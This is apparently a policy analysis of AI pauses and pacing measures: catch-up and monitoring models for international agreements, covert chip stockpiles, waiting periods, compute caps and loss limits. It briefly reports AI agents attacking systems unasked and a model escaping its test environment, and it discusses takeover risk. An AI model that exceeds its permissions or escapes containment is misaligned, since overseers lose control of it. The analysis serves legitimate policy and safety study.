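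| Research and better chips | 1.3 to 2.4 years | 2.2 to 4.0 years | 2.9 to 5.3 years |
| Research but no better chips | 1.5 to 3.1 years | 2.5 to 5.2 years | 3.3 to 6.9 years |
| A tenth of present research, no better chips | 4.7 to 9.9 years | 7.9 to 17 years | 10 to 22 years |
| A hundredth of present research, no better chips | 15 to 31 years | 25 to 52 years | 33 to 69 years |

The last two rows are based on Scher's guess that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and on the assumption that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, as it is for labor in Cotra's simple model. With a tenth of the effort, progress would continue at 32 percent of its earlier pace, so a threefold yearly improvement would become 1.4-fold. Progress could be slower if researchers also lost the compute for their experiments, or faster if people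 secretly used AI models to do the missing researchers' work.

Restricting research gains far more time than freezing chips. For a cluster of 100 H100s in the slow case, freezing chips adds about a year, and cutting research to a tenth adds another eleven years. A halt that limited only hardware would probably start to fail within about five years, sooner than Matthew Barnett expected when he considered chips alone.

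A higher compute requirement would prolong a halt most where progress is already slow. If the dangerous run took 10^29 FLOP instead of 10^27, the slow case would lengthen by about three years in the first row and 13 in the third. Training runs also use chips at well below their full speed, but allowing for this adds less than a year in the first row.

These are dates when a hidden run becomes possible. Whoever attempts one would still need to know the recipe, and finding it might take many failed experiments, each of which uses compute and risks discovery.

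Some people expect limits on hardware to last much longer. In the thread where the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply would often gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms stayed legal. That guess fits the table only if most algorithmic progress depends on scale. If nine tenths of it did, capping compute would slow that progress about as much as cutting research by 99%.

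### A covert project with half a million chips

A government could hide many more chips than a private group. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects the two powers to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a covert project using the rest would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research.

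These numbers are consistent if the 1.5 percent applies only to China's chips, as one passage in Astral Codex Ten suggests. A hidden stock of 500,000 would then mean that China has about 33 million chips, or a sixth of the world's compute. The 2025 survey of known clusters by Pilz and colleagues gave China a similar share, 15 percent. If the percentage applied to all 200 million chips instead, the hidden stock would be 3 million, six times the 500,000 given.

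The estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade is harder to check. An open race would finish the same work in about a year, but the covert project would have only about a two-hundredth of the chips that the rest of the world uses for AI research. If progress varies with the square root of compute, the project would be about 14 times slower and would need about 14 years. With 3 million hidden chips it would need only about six years, so Plan A depends heavily on the lower estimate of hidden chips being right.

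Smuggling shows how hard it may be to find the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. It is well above the Center for a New American Security's earlier estimate, partly because it covers another year, when smugglers moved newer and faster chips.

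If smuggled chips still made up a third of China's total when the deal began, inspectors would have to find more than 95 percent of them to account for 98.5 percent of the total. Epoch AI guesses that journalists and prosecutors have so far detected about a quarter of the diverted compute. Inspectors with China's cooperation could do better, since many of these chips probably sit in ordinary commercial data centers. The chips smuggled so far would be only about 0.3 percent of the 2029 stock, so half a million hidden chips is a plausible figure if smuggling slows.

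Even if China hid its chips, it could struggle to use and replace them. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. To keep every site below that size, China would have to spread 500,000 H100s across more than fifty sites, where they could not easily train one model together. Heavily used chips might also wear out after about five years, and China could not replace them if inspectors controlled new production.

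### Leaked algorithms and the value of slowing a rival

Critics reply that the covert project could use companies' discoveries as soon as they appeared instead of making its own, because Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their research. If published algorithms made the hidden chips three times as effective every year, the 14 years in the rough calculation would fall to about four. If they made the chips 1.4 times as effective every year, the wait would fall to about seven years.

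In the scenario, regulators would try to limit the problem by holding algorithms back and getting most progress from larger training runs. They would also favor improvements that outsiders cannot easily copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software tuned to particular chips. It is doubtful that they could steer research so precisely, since nobody can tell beforehand what an experiment will find. But if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that the benefits of many algorithms depend on scale, many published ideas would do little for a project that could not afford large runs.

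The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that the covert project would both stay secret and move fast enough, and concludes that China would not think it worth trying. One reader of its blog objected that China could sign the deal, run a covert project and still gain if the project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

This is a good argument that China might sign in bad faith, but a weaker one that it would cheat. China would benefit from an American slowdown even if it complied. Cheating adds a small chance of victory and a larger chance that the Americans find out and resume a race in which they are ahead. The argument that China would cheat is stronger late in the agreement, when China might have less to fear from a new race, and it matters most if Chinese leaders think a secret project would stay hidden even if it failed.

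A project with 100,000 hidden chips would be tiny compared with the legal ones under Plan A, but it might be the most powerful in the world under a complete halt in which governments had dismantled the chip industry. Supporters of dismantling the industry answer that a secret AI would then have few robots or data centers to take over, and that the visible effort to build them would invite an attack. This makes sense for an AI that needs an industrial base to be dangerous, but the lack of one would offer less protection against an AI that could do great harm with cyberattacks or a new pathogen.

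### How quickly a follower catches up with a leader that stops

In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist at Texas A&M University asks how much time a country would have to answer a secret breach, and how that time changes during a pause. The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done:

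follower's progress per month = a + δ × G

G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δ × G / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose u is 3.9 and diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month. The follower's catch-up time, T, is then about 12 months, although it starts only six months behind. Its progress slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

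Gan's full model lets research speed up as compute and capability grow. Its main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. For the model to match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion must supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly.

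In a model of a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep building data centers. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating after two years can do research four times as fast as when the pause began. It would need 5.74 months to reach the leader's frozen level instead of 12.

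The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program, which is zero in the main example. If a breach began at month 12, the follower would catch up in 8.61 months. A leader that expected to have a year to respond would therefore be too late if it took ten months to discover the breach.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

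Gan then asks whether both governments would want to keep the agreement. In the main example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and a country that waits while its rival advances scores 0.6. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times per month and costs each country 27 × m.

The chance that a cheat remains undetected for a response window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, while one that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying if

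m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

So a shorter window requires more monitoring. But a country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5. This limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Each country's score after paying for it |
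|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Mutual racing is also stable before month 18.9, so the model shows when cooperation is possible but does not predict that governments will choose it.

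Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
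| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |

Verified safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. The example assumes a pause of 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so that figure does not mark the point when the pause collapses.

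Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. Of the inputs Gan varied in a separate check, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute mattered most. Doubling the length of an unrestricted takeoff from 18 to 36 months moved the date only from 18.9 to 19.1. Because the inputs are illustrative, the dates are poor forecasts, but the mechanism behind them is sound as long as a secret program's compute keeps growing.

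The example also requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause, because that makes cheating no better than complying. A determined cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither government would pay for even at half the price. The monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

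A more dangerous race does not always make the agreement last longer. If racing is dangerous enough, the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than resume racing, so its threat to resume is not credible. When Gan used the high risks in the AI Futures Project's example, cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. During the first six months, safety research had not yet made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible.

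### What Plan A's five-year pause would require

Plan A would pause AI development at the level of top human experts from about 2035 to 2040, three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Extending Gan's equations to the end of the fifth year shortens the catch-up time to a little over one month. For cooperation to last that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

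The two estimates, however, are for different goals. Gan's cheat only has to reach a level that the leader has already reached, and it can copy the leader for most of the way. Plan A's covert project has to get from the shared ceiling to superintelligence with no leader to copy. A follower that passes the frozen leader in Gan's model can no longer copy it either, and the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed.

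Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader never restarts. Solving Gan's equations for the period after the follower catches up shows that it would need about three more years to build AI that beats top experts in every field if its compute kept doubling every six months, and about twenty years if its compute never grew. The follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, so it is not much better equipped than Plan A's covert project.

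Gan's shrinking window and Plan A's decade can therefore both be right if the secret project's compute does not grow. Inspectors would have to control almost every new chip, and both countries would have to be unable to secretly divert their declared data centers. Published algorithms would also have to be of little use to a small project, since they could otherwise make up for the missing chips.

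A temporary lead must not be decisive, either. Gan treats being overtaken as a defeat, even though the leader in the main example could wait the full 36 months and still be the first to beat top experts, at month 39.6. If reaching that level first is all that matters, the breach fails. But a country that got even slightly ahead might be able to disable its rival's weapons or data centers, and then it would not need to reach that level first.

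This last condition is harder to meet at Plan A's ceiling than in Gan's main example, where the pause begins when AI has only just automated machine-learning engineering. Gan assumes that AI at the level of top experts makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. The United States and China would also have equal models under Plan A, so any secret progress would immediately put whichever country cheated ahead. For two equal countries that pause at the lower level, Gan finds that cooperation can last 12.4 months if a decisive lead requires a year of full-speed progress, but cannot begin if it requires only six months.

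Under Plan A, one side would respond to an open breach by threatening to destroy the other side's chips. This threat would also have to work within the shrinking window, which leaves little time to decide whether an alarm is real.

Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection over time, or schedule an earlier restart. Davidson prefers freezing data center construction, which would address the cause more directly, although algorithms could still improve. A government that wanted five years of restraint would do better to decide whether to freeze construction before signing, because every new data center makes a later freeze more expensive.

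## How many months policies short of a halt would gain

The measures AI companies were discussing in late 2026 are much milder than a halt. Each one slows a single part of AI development, such as the start of a training run or the use of new models for research, while work on the other parts continues. The time a measure gains can therefore differ greatly from the number of days it specifies.

### How pacing reached the agenda

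On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might soon move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

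According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the letter began with 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. An early count put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, though many were senior.

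Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and AI agents at several companies had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He proposed three steps:

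- Every frontier developer admits embedded outside evaluators, who can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

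Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. But he was convinced that developers had to slow down at this stage.

The AI Futures Project wants much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) repeats the group's call for a pause and an international agreement, and adds that if China insisted on racing, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that learning to align superintelligence will take many years, and the American lead is far shorter than that. A measure that gains four months would therefore provide a fair part of the time Amodei hopes for, but very little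 of what Lifland thinks is necessary.

### A wait before new models may do research

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the period. The company could still sell the model during that time, so it would lose less revenue than under a ban on release.

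A law would have to define when the wait starts and which models it covers. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting the clock when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period might be 10 days at first and rise to 90. A family of models would come under the rule once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not escape the rule by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a specific incident.

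Researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Each wait would therefore delay progress by less than its own length, but the delay would recur with every new model.

In a simple example, the first new model takes eight months of research, and every later one needs the same amount of work. Each model doubles the pace of research as soon as researchers are allowed to use it. If they have to wait two months, they work at half the speed the new model would allow during that time, which delays the next model by one month.

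| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

If each model doubles the pace of research, a rule requiring two-month waits will have gained three months by the fourth model. If each model raised the pace by only 20 percent, each wait would gain only about ten days. A waiting period gains the most time when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

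Lifland put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming it took effect in January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed fully automated AI research by about two months. It delayed AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, because more waits had accumulated by then. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

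Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, which they point out is well short of Amodei's year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining a year or two would take a wait of roughly six months to a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting AI help with research only if its developer trained it at least nine months earlier.

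Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay automated research by about two weeks and white-collar automation by about four weeks, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland also sees some value in the practice because a company that has learned to keep its newest model away from researchers for two weeks should find it easier to do so for two months.

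### One delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

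*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could let OpenAI overtake Anthropic, but the date when dangerous AI arrives depends on how fast research advances, and Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use what they learn in the meantime.

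The delay deprives Anthropic's researchers of the new model's help for six weeks. If that help would have made research 6 percent faster, the company takes those 42 days to do what it would have done in about 40, and falls a little over two days behind. The loss also occurs only once, whereas a waiting period causes a new one with each model.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks training them further anyway. Outsiders cannot tell, but embedded evaluators might be able to.

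OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also disclosed that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026). Stopping evaluation as well as training probably interrupts more research than postponing a run, but the time gained depends on what the researchers did instead.

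### A cap on research compute

The largest estimated gain comes from limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping this spending at 15 percent of each company's compute, leaving the rest for serving customers, watching for misuse or doing safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of runaway improvement, by a year.

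Their proposal starts with companies disclosing how they use their compute. A company would record every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip and for how long. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety.

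Going from 64 percent to 15 percent would cut the compute for capabilities research by more than three quarters. In Cotra's simple model, where labor and compute matter equally, that alone would roughly halve the pace of research. The slowdown could be greater because AI agents that work on new models also run on chips and count toward the cap, so a company could not make up for the lost experiments by adding automated researchers.

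Research would speed up again as companies bought more chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, so after about 17 months, 15 percent of a company's compute would be as much as 64 percent was at the start. The cap mainly delays the growth in research compute by that long. Human researchers keep working in the meantime, which is consistent with an estimated gain of about a year. To gain much more, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage.

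The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and conversations with customers can become training data. Larsen and Dean would count any job with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company under pressure would have good reason to call as much of its work as possible "safety".

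They want disclosure even if governments choose another measure, because a company could ignore almost any rule on some of its chips and misreport what those chips did. They also think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use that time to set up a more lasting agreement.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November, Pachocki proposed limiting the models themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Perplexity expresses the same measure as a number of equally likely choices, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about each next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss.

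*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal from Pachocki, who expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of roughly 2 if he uses natural logarithms). He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

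The time gained would depend on how soon researchers reached the milestone and how much companies could improve their models without lowering pretraining loss. Companies can improve them a good deal through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace of 14 points a year.

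In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies under such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the time to find better ways to train models.

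Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. These AIs could then probably build more capable models despite the limit.

A company could also raise its measured loss on purpose. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the text that comes next, so a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, yet might still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. Even honest companies would need to agree on a unit. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same passage, but one divides it into 400 pieces and the other into 500. The first has a loss of 2.5 bits per piece and the second only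 2, although they predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per piece would bind Anthropic sooner. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

Another problem is that when the limit ends, companies could apply several months of algorithmic discoveries that they had not yet used in a pretraining run. A thief could also steal the discoveries and apply them sooner. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an "overhang". Other measures create one too, since a company can move its chips back to research when a compute cap ends. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, because the catch-up would have to be very harmful to outweigh the time gained, and because governments might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining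 algorithms as well.

### The estimates together

The estimates use different milestones, so the delays in this table are not directly comparable from row to row.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Fully automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
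| 60- to 90-day wait | Fully automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

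Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days, or about four months. All these estimates come from one family of models, built by the AI Futures Project, so the agreement shows only that the two teams used similar assumptions.

The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how the model estimates when AI will take over programming. Their preferred method starts with how much AI already speeds up programmers. If AI makes them three times as fast, the gain over working without it is 2. They estimate how long that gain takes to double, first to 4 and then to 8, and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI.

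ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one part of a model derived from theirs. An AI researcher has to judge whether an improvement on a test will be valuable in practice, and ronbodkin assumes that AI gets better at this much more slowly than at other research skills. Without any pacing, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029. When the skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date is June 2027. One disputed assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, more than any measure in the table would.

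If ronbodkin is right, a waiting period would probably gain less time, because each new model would contribute less to research. The milestone would also be further away, so gaining time would be less urgent. The time gained from a compute cap depends less on how much models contribute to research, since a cap also slows the experiments that human researchers run.

Governments could combine the measures, but the total gain would not be the sum of the rows. Under a tight compute cap, new models would arrive more slowly and each would speed up research less, so adding a waiting period would gain less time than using one alone.

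### What the law requires and allows

No US law yet requires developers to wait before using a new model for research, caps their research compute or limits their models' pretraining loss. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Those laws give the public more information about what companies are doing but don't limit how fast they develop AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait, its six-week delay and its decision to admit evaluators are all voluntary. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry, which is weaker than requiring them.

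The federal government has nevertheless held back individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The government had published few rules for these decisions. The decisions determined who could use finished models, and a company can keep doing research while its customers wait for access.

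*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
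- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly allow the government to set a speed limit, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to arrive before then, and a two-month wait would not change that.

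Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Lifland supports the first three parts and would let the government block dangerous training. He doubts officials could avoid contested judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably.

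The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to having a regulator at all. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. He predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same rules. His objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act than against a waiting period with a fixed end, under which customers could use a model while researchers waited. His point about China applies to every measure that binds only American companies, but a measure that gains four months uses up much less of the American lead than one that gains a year.

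Companies could act sooner than Congress, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work.

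Antitrust law makes such arrangements risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade unreasonably, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

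A company takes much less legal risk if it slows down on its own, as Anthropic has done. Pachocki's proposal would also let each company adopt the limits individually, though everyone would know the limits were meant to be shared. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

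Some people at these companies think the companies should not set the pace. OpenAI says in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments should decide how fast AI advances, not any single laboratory, company or interest group. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the staff letter, added that voters and officials can't decide this without knowing what companies are training and using internally. But according to 凤凰网, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention a role for government when they proposed on November 30 an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Larsen and colleagues likewise note that Pachocki named nobody to judge whether a company had kept to its limit. They would support his proposal if a reasonable third party made that judgment.

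## Whether arriving later, or in a different way, changes the outcome

Suppose governments can't prevent transformative AI and can only delay it from 2028 to 2030. The delay is worthwhile only if people use the two extra years to make the arrival go better, and if that improvement outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

### What people would have to do with the time

Researchers could use a delay to learn how to make AI safe. They would need models advanced enough to study, chips to study them with, and results that still hold for stronger models. Amodei compares doing this research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and he calls current models a "gold mine".

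Governments could use a delay to build institutions, but four months would do little for a law that takes effect 18 months after signing, as most of the SAFE AI Act does. Voters could also use the time to decide how much risk to accept, if companies disclosed what they were building.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that only alignment research matters, because no other preparation will save anyone if superintelligence is misaligned, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. This reasoning works for problems such as disease, but less well for the question of who controls the superintelligence, because someone will already control it by then and may want to keep that control.

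### An equation for the risk

Gan, whose agreement game showed how growing compute can undermine a pause, also models how the danger itself changes over time:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI beats top experts in every field. Gan calls the stretch between them the takeoff period. The equation has three other parts:

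- h(F) is the "state hazard", the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It builds up month by month.
- k(F) is the "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises. Going half as fast halves this danger each month but doubles the number of months, so the total stays the same.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers for every later model.

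If the monthly dangers add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 to S. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later model is 36 percent as dangerous as it would have been. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and H is 1.386, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developer instead pauses for a year at the start and then follows the same path, H for that path falls to about 0.49. The model in use during the pause adds 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

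These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of how large the effect is. The AI Futures Project guessed that a government cap on each company's risk would cut the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) chose a value for the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would produce the same reduction. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity.

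That second paper shows how much depends on this unknown. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger under a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's example, the last model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a developer put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

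### When delay adds danger

Delay makes things worse if nobody learns anything from it, because the steps to stronger models are still just as dangerous and people live with each dangerous model for longer.

A month's pause reduces total risk only if that month's safety research removes more future danger than the existing model causes during the month. At the start of Gan's takeoff, a pause with ordinary safety spending removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. The two amounts become equal about 16 months in, by which time the existing model is very dangerous and less of the takeoff remains. After that, a pause increases the risk. Moving all the compute from capability research to safety research delays this turning point by less than a month.

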